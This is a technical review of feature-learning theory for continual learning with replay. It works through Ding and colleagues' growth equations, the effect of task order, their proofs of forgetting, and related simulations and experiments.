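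Which of the two features a network learns depends largely on its starting weights, so several networks together are likely to learn both. Allen-Zhu and Li's results on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this. They trained ten copies of a standard image network to nearly perfect training accuracy. Individual copies averaged 71.7% accuracy on test images, and their combined output reached 76.9%.

Jelassi and Li (2022), in *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning*, studied data in which every example has the same feature, but the feature is weak in a small fraction of them. With ordinary gradient descent, the network learns the feature from the strong examples. Once the gradients from those examples vanish, it memorizes the noise in the weak ones. Momentum can prevent this, because the accumulated steps still point along the feature after the current gradient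 has become small. This overshoot worsens the stability gap, but here it helps the network keep learning the feature.

To test this on real images, Jelassi and Li shuffled the color channels in a random 10% of CIFAR-10. Networks trained with and without momentum both fitted all the training images, but momentum raised test accuracy from 68.3% to 79.5% overall and from 34.8% to 53.3% on the altered images. The results agree with the theory but do not prove that the networks memorized noise, since images with unusual colors may be harder to classify for other reasons.

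### Which assumptions are there for convenience

Ding and colleagues trace this style of analysis to Allen-Zhu and Li's work on adversarial training, which makes networks robust to deliberately misleading inputs. Researchers have since applied it to transformers, diffusion models and federated learning, among other subjects. Ding and colleagues use Jelassi and Li's cubic network and extend the analysis to replay.

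Several of the assumptions are simplifications. Jelassi and Li chose the cube because it is the lowest power that makes the network nonlinear without making every output positive, as squaring would. They kept the noise at right angles to the feature to simplify the analysis, which is also the reason given by Cao and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues. The feature fills its own patch at the same strength in every example of a task, whereas a real wheel varies in size and may be half hidden. Because the output layer is fixed, the model cannot describe forgetting that occurs there.

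The proofs also require small starting weights and very high-dimensional inputs. For q = 3, Cao and colleagues need d to be at least on the order of n⁴ times the fourth power of the number of neurons. With 100 examples, n⁴ alone is 100 million. These conditions make the proof work, but the same behavior may well occur in much smaller dimensions. The weights must also be able to move far from their starting values, unlike in lazy training.

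The cube affects the result more than the other simplifications do. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with the ReLU, the standard choice in practice, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The paper also allows the noise to overlap with the feature and a small fraction of the training labels to be wrong.

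The ReLU has a slope of 1 for any positive input, so an active neuron learns at the same speed whether its response is large or small, and an early lead for either the feature or the noise no longer grows. The network learns the feature and memorizes noise together, and the ratio between the two stays at roughly SNR² throughout training. A network can memorize all the noise in its training data and still classify new examples well, as long as its response to the feature is larger than its random response to new noise.

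The threshold now depends on n·d·SNR⁴. The network classifies new examples well if this quantity is above a constant, and poorly if it is below a smaller constant. With 100 examples, 1,000 dimensions and the constant set to one, the required SNR is about 0.06, compared with 0.22 for the cubic network. The exact threshold in the cubic model therefore can't be used to predict what a practical network needs. In both models, however, a stronger feature and more examples favor good test accuracy, and the training loss goes to zero whether test accuracy is good or poor.

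Kou and colleagues checked their result in simulations with 20 training examples, a tenth of them mislabeled. The training loss fell below 0.01 for every combination of dimension and signal strength they tried, but the test error was low for only some of them. With 100 dimensions and an SNR of 0.5, the test error was 10%, the lowest possible value when a tenth of the test labels are also wrong.

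## How replay builds up old features across a sequence of tasks

The growth equation for signal learning, Γ, describes a network trained on only one task. When the loss contains several tasks, examples from one task can strengthen another task's feature. For example, training on motorcycles can strengthen a network's response to bicycle wheels.

Ding and colleagues work this out for full replay. In their model, each task p has its own feature v_p and signal strength α_p. Training on task p's examples moves a neuron's weights along v_p at a rate proportional to α_p³Γ_p², where Γ_p is the neuron's signal learning for that task. When the weights move a distance x along v_p, Γ_k rises by A_(p,k)·x, where A_(p,k) is the feature overlap of tasks p and k. In session m the loss is the average over tasks 1 to m, so one step changes Γ_k as follows:

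Γ_k ← Γ_k + (3η/m) Σ_p ℓ_p α_p³ A_(p,k) Γ_p²

The sum runs over all m tasks, and ℓ_p is the weight ℓ from the single-task equation, averaged over task p's examples. A feature's overlap with itself is 1, so when m = 1 the equation reduces to the single-task equation.

Signal strength matters much more than overlap. Doubling α_p makes task p's contribution eight times as large, while doubling the overlap only doubles it.

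### Replay compared with training on the newest task alone

Without replay, the loss contains only task m. The table compares training with and without replay term by term, omitting the common factor of 3η.

| Source of growth in Γ_k | Full replay | Newest task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Task k's own examples | ℓ_k α_k³ Γ_k² / m | 0 |
| Each other old task p | ℓ_p α_p³ A_(p,k) Γ_p² / m | 0 |
| The newest task, m | ℓ_m α_m³ A_(m,k) Γ_m² / m | ℓ_m α_m³ A_(m,k) Γ_m² |

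Replay adds the first two rows but divides the third by m. Suppose there are three tasks, each with a signal strength of 1 and the same Γ and ℓ. Compared with training on the first task alone, that task's feature grows (1 + 2A)/3 times as fast with replay and A times as fast without it. For unrelated tasks (A = 0), these factors are 0.33 and 0. With an overlap of A = 0.5 they are 0.67 and 0.5, and with identical features (A = 1) both are 1.

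Replay can slow the growth of an old feature. If the overlap is 0.5 and the newest task has a signal strength of 2, the old feature grows at a rate of 1.83 with replay and 4 without it. When the new task is strong and closely related, the old feature grows faster if the loss includes only the new task's data.

In practice, a speech recognizer in *Efficient Rehearsal for Continual Learning in ASR via Singular Value Tuning* (2026) similarly improved on one Dutch dataset while it trained on another, even with ordinary fine-tuning.

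Ding and colleagues assume that no two features have a negative overlap. Every term is then positive or zero, so neither kind of training can reduce Γ_k, and an old task can lose accuracy only if the network's responses to noise outgrow its response to the feature. Replay therefore helps in this model by keeping the old feature growing even when no later task resembles the old one, not by protecting it from erosion. *Understanding the Forgetting of (Replay-based) Continual Learning via Feature Learning* (Wan, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that features with negative overlap can do more direct damage.

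The factor ℓ_k limits this growth. Once the network fits the old examples, whether through the feature or memorized noise, further growth has to come from other tasks, whose examples it does not yet fit.

The equation also applies to the newest task's feature, which the replayed tasks help the network learn in proportion to their overlap with it. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) describes a replay method that uses this kind of similarity. When a new task arrives, the method estimates how similar it is to each past task and mostly replays data from the closest ones. Networks learned new tasks better with this method than with existing replay methods. To keep older skills stable, the method also trains the network to match the outputs of saved copies of itself.

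### Keeping a learned feature and recovering a missed one

Whether the network classifies task k correctly depends on whether Γ_k or the noise responses grow first. The calculation is much the same as for one task. Let N = σ√d be the typical length of a noise vector, and let

S_k(m) = Σ_p α_p³ A_(p,k)

be the cumulative signal for task k from tasks 1 to m. If the values of Γ_p are all of similar size, Γ_k grows at a rate proportional to S_k(m)/m. The response to one example's noise grows at a rate proportional to N²/(nm), where n is the number of examples per task. Averaging over m tasks slows both equally, so m cancels. The feature grows first if

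S_k(m)·Γ_start > N²·Φ_start/n

where Γ_start and Φ_start are the values at the beginning of the session. These starting values make the difference between learning a task, keeping it and recovering it. In the table, σ₀ is the standard deviation of the initial weights and R is the number of neurons. The last column gives the size that S_k(m)/N³ must exceed, up to a constant factor.

| State of task k | Γ_start | Φ_start | Required S_k(m)/N³ |
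|---|---|---|---|
| New | σ₀ | σ₀N | 1/n |
| Feature learned | 1/(α_k R^(1/3)) | σ₀N | α_k R^(1/3) σ₀/n |
| Noise memorized | σ₀ | 1/R^(1/3) | 1/(n R^(1/3) σ₀N) |

The first row is the old condition n·SNR³ > 1, with the cumulative signal in place of α³. The other two rows match the main part of the conditions that Ding and colleagues prove. In full, their condition for keeping a learned task is

S_k(m)/N³ ≳ (α_k R^(1/3) σ₀/n)·[1 − (k−1)/m + nm/√d]

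where ≳ means "greater than, up to a constant factor". The bracket presumably allows for the share of sessions in which task k's noise is in the loss, and for the small overlaps between different noise vectors. If the condition holds, the probability of error on a new example from task k is still close to zero after session m. The condition for recovery, as in the last row, is

S_k(m)/N³ ≳ 1/(n R^(1/3) σ₀N)

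Here the probability of error was close to one half after session k, and falls close to zero by the end of session m.

Keeping a feature takes much less signal than learning it, and recovering one takes much more. With 10 neurons, 10 examples per task, 1,000 dimensions and α_k = 1, the scaling that Ding and colleagues assume gives σ₀ ≈ 0.028 and N ≈ 0.93. If the constants are set to one, the entries in the last column are 0.1 for learning a feature, 0.006 for keeping it and 1.8 for recovering it. A learned feature starts out larger than the noise, and growth in proportion to the square widens the gap, whereas after a failure the noise starts out larger.

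Recovery is therefore possible but difficult. Suppose the first task has an SNR of 0.37, too low to learn from 10 examples, and the second task has an overlap of 0.5 with it. To satisfy the recovery condition, the second task needs an SNR of about 1.5, four times as high. A lower SNR may be enough in practice, because the calculation treats all the Γ_p as equal, whereas a strong second task would quickly increase its own Γ, and half of that increase would carry over to the first task.

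The theorems concern particular moments in training. When the noise responses have just reached the level in the table, yF is only about 1, so ℓ is still about a quarter and the old examples produce a substantial gradient. Training for much longer drives ℓ close to zero, and the recovery theorem does not cover that case. The condition for keeping a task is not a sharp dividing line, because the same theorem gives a range in which the network forgets a learned task despite full replay, and for large d the two ranges overlap.

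### Whether strong tasks should come first

Ding and colleagues advise placing tasks with strong signals early in the sequence. The argument rests on a weighted form of the cumulative signal, which appears in their conditions for failing to learn a task:

Σ_p [1 − (p−1)/m] α_p³ A_(p,k)

The network fails on task k if this sum, divided by N³, is below roughly 1/n. The proof also uses a lower limit to control the noise terms. The coefficient in square brackets is the share of sessions in which task p's data are present. Task p enters the loss in session p and stays there, so it is present in m − p + 1 of the m sessions. With three tasks, the coefficients are 1 for the first, 2/3 for the second and 1/3 for the third.

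Take three tasks with signal strengths of 3, 2 and 1, so that the cubes are 27, 8 and 1, and let every pair have an overlap of 0.5. If the strongest task goes first, the weighted signal for the weakest is

27·0.5·1 + 8·0.5·(2/3) + 1·(1/3) = 16.5

If the weakest goes first and the strongest last, it is

1·1 + 8·0.5·(2/3) + 27·0.5·(1/3) ≈ 8.2

The table gives the weighted signal for all three tasks.

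| Overlap | Order | Strongest task | Middle task | Weakest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Strongest first | 29.8 | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | Weakest first | 12.2 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| 0 | Strongest first | 27 | 5.3 | 0.33 |
| 0 | Weakest first | 9 | 5.3 | 1 |

All three tasks benefit from putting the strongest first when the overlap is 0.5. With no overlap, each task benefits only from its own data, so this order helps the strongest task at the expense of the weakest. The advice therefore depends on the tasks being related, though in this example an overlap of only about 0.04 is enough to make the two orders equally good for the weakest task.

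The coefficients are approximate because the proof divides by the final number of tasks in every session, although the loss contains only one task in session 1 and two in session 2. Using the actual number changes the coefficients from 1, 2/3 and 1/3 to 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33, which strengthens the case for putting strong tasks first. With an overlap of 0.5, the weighted signals for the weakest task become 28.4 and 9.7. However, once the network fits the strong task's examples, their ℓ is close to zero, so later sessions add little even though the task is still in the loss.

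A more serious limit on the advice is that the conditions for keeping and recovering a task use the plain sum S_k(m). After all three sessions, this sum is 18.5 for the weakest task in either order. Order matters more for how well the network first learns the task, because the sum then includes only the tasks up to that point. That sum is 18.5 if the weakest task comes last but only 1 if it comes first. So a strong related task helps the network learn a weak task that comes later, and keep or recover one that came earlier. Ding and colleagues also note that strong, related tasks between k and m help the network retain task k. These effects are hard to reduce to a rule that the strongest task should always go first.

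Research on sequential training without replay has led to different advice. In *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, Li and Hiratani (2025) calculated the average final error of a linear network as a function of the similarities between tasks. They found that, in many cases, tasks should go from least to most typical, and consecutive tasks should be dissimilar. In one example, five tasks formed a chain in which each resembled its neighbors most. Learning them in chain order was among the worst choices, and the worst order produced about seven times the error of the best.

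Both rules also improved average accuracy in image classification. Li and Hiratani measured the similarity of two tasks by training a network on one and testing it on the other. Ordering the tasks from least to most typical by this measure gave better results than the reverse order or a random one on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

A typical task overlaps with many others, so Ding and colleagues' formula would favor putting it first, whereas Li and Hiratani put it last. Replay probably explains the difference, because the last task affects the final weights most directly without replay, while the first task's data stay in the loss longest with full replay.

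Even without replay, the best task order depends on the setting. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) derived upper limits on forgetting for models that see each example once. Their proofs assume a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, so they do not cover neural networks. If the loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the limit is lower when similar tasks are spaced apart, provided there is enough data per task. With less data, it is lower when similar tasks are grouped together. For convex losses in general, grouping gives the lower limit. Because these are only upper limits, the order with the lower one may not cause less forgetting in practice. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) reports that random orders reduce forgetting, while greedily choosing the next task can increase it if each task appears only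 once.

All such rules also require some knowledge of the tasks in advance. Anyone who already has all the data can often train on every task together, and without it there is usually no choice of order.

### Simulations with three tasks

Ding and colleagues tested their theory on a network with 10 neurons and 1,000-dimensional patches. The network learned three tasks in turn with full replay, using 10 examples per task and 50 passes over the data in each session. The tasks had SNRs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Since the noise was the same for all three, their signal strengths were in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, as in the example above, and the formula gives the same relative values. The table compares these values with the results reported for the weakest task.

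| Overlap | Formula, strongest first | Formula, weakest first | Reported result for the weakest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.4 | Too little signal in either order |
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 5.3 | Feature overtakes noise only if the strongest task goes first |
| 0.7 | 23.0 | 11.0 | More signal learning if the strongest task goes first |

Signal learning increased with overlap in both orders, which is good evidence for the factor A_(p,k) in the growth equation. The evidence on ordering is weaker, because the paper is inconsistent about which plots show which order. Its appendix also reports that at an overlap of 0.1, the weakest task had poor accuracy when it came last and much better accuracy when it came earlier, the opposite of what the advice implies.

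The simulations do not confirm the thresholds. With 10 examples and all constants set to one, a single task needs an SNR of about 0.46, and the contributions of the other two tasks do not make up the shortfall. Yet the network learned features, and noise memorization stayed fairly stable, so the unknown constants evidently matter at this size. Because the simulated data follow the model exactly, the results cannot show whether the same is true of real images.

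### Bicycles, motorcycles and noisy pears

To find out, Ding and colleagues ran two tests on CIFAR-100 photographs using a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. Each task was to distinguish one kind of object from a random selection of others. The tasks shared all the hidden layers, but each had its own output head so that interference in the output layer would not obscure changes in the features. Both tests used full replay.

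In the first test, the network learned to recognize bicycles and then either motorcycles or orchids. Replay maintained bicycle accuracy in both cases. But bicycle accuracy was higher after motorcycles than after orchids, and learning motorcycles raised it above its earlier level. The growth equation predicts this if bicycles and motorcycles have overlapping features.

The design has no comparison without replay, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from replay. According to the growth equation, motorcycles would help even without it. The test also did not measure the overlap in the hidden layers. It used the CIFAR-100 categories, which put bicycles and motorcycles in the same group of vehicles, as a stand-in for the features that the network uses. The test compared only one pair of sequences, so some other difference between motorcycles and orchids could also explain the result.

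The second test used images of apples and pears. The first task was to recognize apples, either in clean images or in images with strong added noise. The second task was always to recognize pears in images with the same noise. Accuracy on the noisy pears was about 66% after clean apples and 59% after noisy ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

Both cases used the same task order and differed only in the quality of the apple images, so the result doesn't test whether strong tasks should come first, although Ding and colleagues present it as evidence for that. It does show that a related task with a clearer signal helps the network learn a noisy one, which confirms part of the theory. A test of ordering would train one network on clean apples and then noisy pears, train another in the reverse order, and measure performance on both tasks at the end. The experiment also can't separate the benefit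 of features the network had already learned from the benefit of replaying clean images alongside the pears, because the apples stayed in the loss during the second session.

Language models trained with replay can also improve on an old task while learning later ones, but not on every task. *Beyond Retention* (2026) reports that with replay, accuracy on C-Stance, which involves identifying the attitude expressed in a text, rose from 66.0% to 76.0% over the next three tasks. In the same sequence, performance on a code generation task fell to 8.37%, compared with 10.50% without replay. The paper attributes the gain to shared linguistic structure and the loss to the indiscriminate mixing of gradients, but these scores don't measure how the features changed.

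### Which images a network remembers

If strong features grow first and are easier to keep, networks should mostly remember what they learned quickly. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, examined this for individual images. They divided CIFAR-100 into two tasks and trained ten ResNet-18 networks on the first task, then the second. To measure how early a network had learned each test image from the first task, they recorded the share of training passes after which the network classified it correctly.

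After training on the second task without replay, the networks usually remembered the images they had learned early and forgot those they had learned late. The correlation between learning speed and the share of networks that remembered an image was 0.995. This figure overstates how predictable single images are, because Hacohen and Tuytelaars grouped images with similar retention and averaged their learning speeds before calculating it.

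They then added replay buffers of 1,000 to 10,000 images. Networks with larger buffers remembered most of the images that networks with smaller buffers remembered, plus others that they had learned more slowly. This fits the idea that replay gives weaker features the extra growth they need. The support is only indirect, because in Ding and colleagues' model all examples of a task have the same signal strength, and an image may be slow to learn for other reasons, such as an unusual background.

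The best images to store were those that the networks had learned at medium speed. A buffer of these gave higher accuracy than a random sample of the same size. Hacohen and Tuytelaars suggest that a network will probably remember the images it learned fastest without replay, and forget the ones it learned slowest even with replay. A similar reason to leave out the fastest-learned images is that their ℓ in the growth equation is already small.

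## Why forgetting can occur even when every old example is replayed

Ding and colleagues prove two negative results about full replay. In the first, the network fails to learn a task during that task's session and still fails on it several sessions later. In the second, the network learns a task and then forgets it. Only the second meets their definition of catastrophic forgetting, but memorized noise causes both failures.

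The old feature itself never shrinks, even if every later task is unrelated to task k. The model has no negative overlaps, so no term in the growth equation can reduce Γ_k.

Ding and colleagues' equation rules out their own description of their simulations, in which new tasks overwrite earlier ones and old signal components decay.

### A task that the network never learns

Lemma 1 covers a task k whose weighted cumulative signal, divided by N³, is below about 1/n. (As before, N is the typical length of a noise vector, n the number of examples per task, R the number of neurons and σ₀ the standard deviation of the starting weights.) The proof has four steps:

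1. The feature stays near its starting size. While every Γ_p is about σ₀, each training step adds an amount proportional to σ₀² to Γ_k. Over the permitted number of steps, these additions come to no more than about σ₀.
2. The noise responses grow almost independently of one another. Inner products between different noise vectors are smaller than the squared length of one vector by a factor of about √d, so each example's own noise dominates the growth of its Φ.
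3. After about nm/(ησ₀N³) steps, the largest yΦ for an example reaches R^(−1/3). Its cube is 1/R, so R neurons with this response would together raise yF by 1.
4. Later sessions start from these weights. By some point in session m, yΦ has grown to R^(−1/4), while Γ_k is still about σ₀.

With 10 neurons, the memorized response rises from 0.46 to 0.56 in the last step. Replay contributes to this rise because a stored example contains its noise as well as its feature, and replaying it strengthens whichever of the two the network already responds to.

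### A task that the network learns and then loses

In Lemma 3, the feature response α_kΓ_k has reached R^(−1/3) by the end of session k, while the noise responses are smaller, still close to their starting size of σ₀N. Both then grow during the later sessions. The proof compares T_v, the time the feature response takes to reach R^(−1/4), with T_ξ, the time the noise response takes to reach the higher level R^(−1/5). If the cumulative signal is weak enough, T_ξ is shorter than T_v.

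With 10 neurons, the feature response is then at most 0.56 and the noise response is 0.63. The noise response has become larger even though the feature may well have grown since the network learned the task.

One step in this argument is doubtful. It needs a lower limit on the time the feature takes, but the formula for T_v gives only an upper limit, so the feature could take much less time.

### From memorized noise to errors on new examples

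A large Φ means that the network responds strongly to the noise in one training example, so the proofs need a further argument to show that it misclassifies new examples.

The argument is sound for a task that was never learned. The memorized noise gives the weights a substantial component in at least one direction. A lemma from Jelassi and Li shows that the neurons' total response to fresh Gaussian noise is therefore rarely close to zero. The probability that it is smaller than εσ³ in magnitude is at most of order ε^(1/3). Because the noise is symmetric, this response favors the wrong label about half the time. The unlearned feature contributes at most about Rα_k³σ₀³, which is too little to correct the error, so the probability of error is close to one half.

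For the learned task, Ding and colleagues use a shorter argument that treats the response to fresh noise as if it were as large as the response to memorized noise, which is actually much larger. With 10 neurons, 10 examples per task and 1,000 dimensions, under the scaling that the theorems assume, a neuron that responds to a memorized noise vector with 0.46 responds to a fresh one with only about 0.03, and most of that comes from the random starting weights. This is enough to outweigh the response of 0.008 that an unlearned feature with a signal strength of 0.3 produces, but not the 0.46 that a learned feature produces.

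The growth equations allow a rough estimate, inferred here and not given in the paper, of when fresh noise could outweigh a learned feature. If the network has memorized all mn examples, its response to fresh noise is about √(mn/d) times its response to memorized noise. The two responses become comparable only when the total number of examples, mn, approaches the number of dimensions, d, whereas the theorems assume that n is far smaller than d. This suggests a gap in the most important part of the proof of forgetting.

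### Whether the conditions can hold

Each negative result applies only if the cumulative signal lies between a lower and an upper limit. Theorem 1, which covers the task that was never learned, first requires

k²/(R^(2/3)σ₀²σ²d^(13/6)) ≲ (weighted signal for task k)/N³ ≲ 1/n

Ding and colleagues also assume that σ scales as d^(−0.51) and σ₀ as (n/R)^(1/3)d^(−0.52). Substituting these values turns the lower limit into k²n^(−2/3)d^(−0.107). With all constants set to one, it is below the upper limit only if

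d > k^18.75 · n^3.125

| Task | Smallest d with 10 examples per task | Smallest d with 100 examples per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 1.8 million |
| 2 | 590 million | 780 billion |
| 3 | 1.2 trillion | 1,600 trillion |

For comparison, a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 dimensions. The simulations used 1,000, which is too few even for the first task. The required d is extremely sensitive to the unknown constants, since a factor of 2 in either limit changes it by a factor of more than 600. The estimates of d show that the theorem describes a limit of very large d, but they are not real thresholds.

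A more basic problem with the second part of Theorem 1, on persistent failure, is that no task satisfies its condition when d is large, which is where the proof applies. The lower limit becomes (m² − k²)n^(−1/3)d^0.03, which rises with d, while the upper limit is still 1/n. With constants set to one, the lower limit is always larger than the upper limit. Other constants could allow some tasks to satisfy the condition, but only for small d.

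The result is probably still true. The lower limit exists because the proof uses the feature's growth to bound how long the examples keep producing large gradients, and this bound becomes useless if the feature is very weak. A task with no signal therefore falls outside the theorem, although no network could learn it. The growth equations also directly support the claim that failure persists, since a task whose noise the network has memorized needs far more signal to be learned than a new task does.

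The definition of the data has a smaller error. The printed formula for the noise covariance gives a negative variance in some directions when features overlap. Projecting the noise onto the directions perpendicular to all the features would fix this.

### Forgetting and retention under the same conditions

Theorem 2 gives one range of cumulative signal in which the network forgets a learned task and another in which it retains it:

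forgetting: m²n^(−2/3)d^(−0.107) ≲ S_k(m)/N³ ≲ α_kR^(1/3)/n

retention: S_k(m)/N³ ≳ σ₀ · (α_kR^(1/3)/n) · [1 − (k−1)/m + nm/√d]

The retention threshold equals the upper limit for forgetting times σ₀ and a bracketed factor that is at most about 1 when d is large. Because σ₀ is small, the two ranges overlap. The whole forgetting range lies above the retention threshold.

For the first of two tasks, with a signal strength of 0.5 and the same sizes as before, retention requires a value of only about 0.005, and the task's own signal already provides 0.15. No value can satisfy the forgetting condition, which requires it to be both above 0.41 and below 0.11. At much larger d, some values can satisfy the forgetting condition, though for the first task this also requires roughly more neurons than examples. All of those values also satisfy the retention condition.

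Retention and forgetting, as proved, cannot both occur in the same training run. In the proof of retention, the feature response reaches R^(−1/5) before the noise response passes R^(−1/3). In the proof of forgetting, the noise response reaches R^(−1/5) before the feature response reaches R^(−1/4). The theorem's wording alone does not rule out both outcomes in one run, because it states only that "there exist training times" T_k and T_m with the given properties. If each part of the theorem could use its own T_m, the network might classify task k correctly at one point in session m and misclassify it at another, and both parts would hold.

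The conflict probably comes from the formula for T_v, which uses σ₀ as the feature's starting value even though the network has already learned the feature, so its value is larger. With the correct starting value, the noise overtakes the feature only if S_k(m)/N³ is below about σ₀α_kR^(1/3)/n, which is roughly where the retention range begins. An early task that meets the theorem's condition for learning is already well above this level, and S_k(m) cannot fall when overlaps are non-negative. So the model gives good reason to expect that some tasks will never be learned despite full replay, but much weaker reason to expect that a network will lose a task it has properly learned.

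### The low-signal simulation

Ding and colleagues also report forgetting in a simulation. Noise memorization had stayed fairly stable in their main simulations, so they increased the number of examples per task from 10 to 100, reduced the signal strength of all three tasks to 0.06 and set the overlap to 0.01. The network performed well on the first task during that task's session, with signal learning ahead of noise memorization, but forgot it as the other two tasks were added. Raising the overlap to 0.3 and 0.7 reduced the forgetting.

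This is direct evidence that a small network can lose a task under full replay, and that related tasks help to prevent it. It does not test Theorem 2, because the first task's S/N³ is far below the theorem's threshold for a learned task. With a noise level of 0.1 and 1,000 dimensions, as in the main simulations, S/N³ is about 0.000007. The threshold is about 0.04, some 6,000 times as much. If 0.06 was the SNR and not the signal strength, the value is still about 190 times too low.

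The growth equations do not explain the run either. With a learning rate of 0.1 and starting weights of about 0.1, they predict that the network will memorize the noise after about 200 steps and learn the feature after about 310,000. The run's 50 passes over 100 examples take at most 5,000 steps, in which Γ would rise only from 0.100 to 0.102, so by this calculation the network should not have learned the first task.

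The overlap also changes the cumulative signal too little to explain the result. With three equally strong tasks, the sum for task 1 is α³(1 + 2A), which is 1.02α³ at an overlap of 0.01 and 2.4α³ at 0.7. Both values are far from the theorem's threshold. The result more likely occurs because 300 examples in 1,000 dimensions let memorized noise noticeably affect new examples, which is consistent with the estimate above.

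### Evidence from real images

No experiment in the paper shows this kind of forgetting in real data. In the CIFAR-100 test with bicycles, the network kept its accuracy under full replay whether the second task was motorcycles or orchids.

The closest evidence from real data is about networks that learn a task less well than they could. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) split datasets into two random halves and trained networks on the first half, then on all the data. This is full replay with two tasks that have identical features. These networks consistently did worse on unseen examples than networks trained from random weights on all the data, and the gap was larger when the first portion of the data was smaller. Logistic regression, which has a convex loss, did not do significantly worse.

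Shin, Oh and colleagues (2024) attribute this deficit primarily to noise memorization. That fits Lemma 1, in which noise from an early session remains in the weights even after better data arrive. However, *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* found no such deficit under standard training methods, including data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, so the problem may be rare in practice. None of this work measured forgetting of a task the network had already learned.

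### Possible remedies

Ding and colleagues did not test early stopping, larger datasets or weight decay as remedies, so the claims below are inferences from the growth equations and from work on single tasks.

Early stopping should help protect a feature that the network has already learned, because it leaves less time for noise to accumulate. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual examples. In Lemma 1, though, the noise grows first, so stopping early enough to avoid it would mean stopping before the network learns the feature. Choosing when to stop would also require held-out examples from every old task, and the new task might need more training than the network can undergo without forgetting the old ones.

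More data per task should help in both cases, as it does with a single task, because it slows the growth of each noise response but not of the feature. Because full replay already uses every old example, getting more data for an old task means collecting new examples or perhaps augmenting the existing ones. Extra examples of an unrelated new task would not strengthen the old feature.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If its strength is λ, it subtracts ηλΓ from the feature's growth and ηλΦ from the noise's. Early in training, when ℓ is about 1/2, each quantity grows only if it exceeds a minimum size:

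Γ > λ/(1.5α³) and yΦ > λn/(1.5N²)

Suppose Γ and yΦ both start at 0.1, the SNR is 0.3 and N is 1. With 100 examples, the noise shrinks if the weight decay λ is above 0.0015, and the feature grows if λ is below 0.004, so a λ of 0.002 suppresses the noise while the network still learns the feature. With 10 examples, suppressing the noise requires a λ above 0.015, which also suppresses the feature. Weight decay can therefore suppress noise when the feature would have outgrown it anyway, but it cannot make the network learn a task with too little signal. It also removes the guarantee that Γ_k never falls, though under full replay a shrinking feature would raise the loss on old examples and so strengthen the gradient that restores it.

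The effect also depends on the size of λ and on the optimizer. Jelassi and Li proved that gradient descent memorizes weak examples even with tiny weight decay. *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (2021) simulated a similar model with 200 examples and light regularization. Features dominated under gradient descent, but noise dominated under Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. Small batches can reverse the result for Adam. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the shared feature appears in every small batch, while each example's noise appears in only a few steps, so weight decay erases the memorized noise before the example returns.

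A more drastic option, called Shrink and Perturb, is to shrink all the weights between sessions and add a little randomness. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) describes its aim as forgetting memorized noise while keeping learned features. In the growth equations, shrinking alone would not change whether Γ or Φ grows first, because it reduces both by the same factor. Enough added randomness would bring both back toward their starting sizes, so a task whose noise the network had memorized would need only about as much signal as a new one. But the same randomness would also reduce the head start of features the network had already learned.

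## How the angle between task features changes what replay must do

In Ding and colleagues' model, no two features have a negative overlap, so new training can only add to an old feature. Outside this model, features can be opposed. Suppose the first task is to recognize bicycles, and the second is to pick out sleds from photographs of sleds and cars. Wheels indicate "yes" in the first task and "no" in the second, so learning the second task weakens the response to wheels that the first task needs.

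The overlap of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 at 0°, 0 at 90°, −0.5 at 120° and −1 at 180°. The sign depends on how the labels are assigned. If "sled" and "car" swap labels in the second task, an overlap of −0.5 becomes 0.5. A network with a separate trainable head for each task could learn this swap, but in the model all tasks share one fixed output layer.

### Growth with a negative overlap

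The growth equation extends directly to this case, though the extension and the numbers below are not from Ding and colleagues. For an old task k and a new task m with overlap −a, one step of full replay gives

Γ_k ← Γ_k + (3η/2)·[ℓ_k α_k³ Γ_k² − a·ℓ_m α_m³ Γ_m²]

The old feature shrinks whenever a·ℓ_m α_m³ Γ_m² is larger than the replayed term, ℓ_k α_k³ Γ_k².

This example has two neurons, signal strengths of 1, an overlap of −0.5 and no noise. One neuron has learned the old task and has Γ_k = 1.5, so the old output is 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 and ℓ_k is only 0.033. Learning moved this neuron along the old feature, which also gave it Γ_m = −0.75. It therefore pushes new examples toward the wrong label, and ℓ_m is 0.60. The other neuron starts with Γ_m = 0.1 and will learn the new task. The table follows the old neuron until the new task's output also reaches 3.4.

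| Point in the new session | Γ_k | Γ_m | Replayed term | Subtracted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.50 | −0.75 | 0.074 | 0.170 |
| Lowest Γ_k | 1.47 | −0.57 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| End | 1.80 | −0.19 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

The same feedback that causes the stability gap makes the old feature shrink until the two terms balance and then grow. Without replay, the feature would keep shrinking, and Γ_k would end at 1.17.

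The neuron that learns the new task does further damage. As its Γ_m rises to 1.5, its Γ_k falls to −0.75, so it contributes −0.42 to the old output. Here is the old output at the end of the session for three overlaps, with the replay figures rounded:

| Overlap | Angle | Without replay | With full replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 104° | 2.9 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 1.2 | 5 |
| −0.75 | 139° | −1.0 | 4 |

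A negative output means the wrong label. Without replay, the old output becomes negative when the angle exceeds about 130°. With replay, the old output at 139° drops to about 2 and then recovers. It ends above 3.4 in all three cases because the network keeps training on the old examples.

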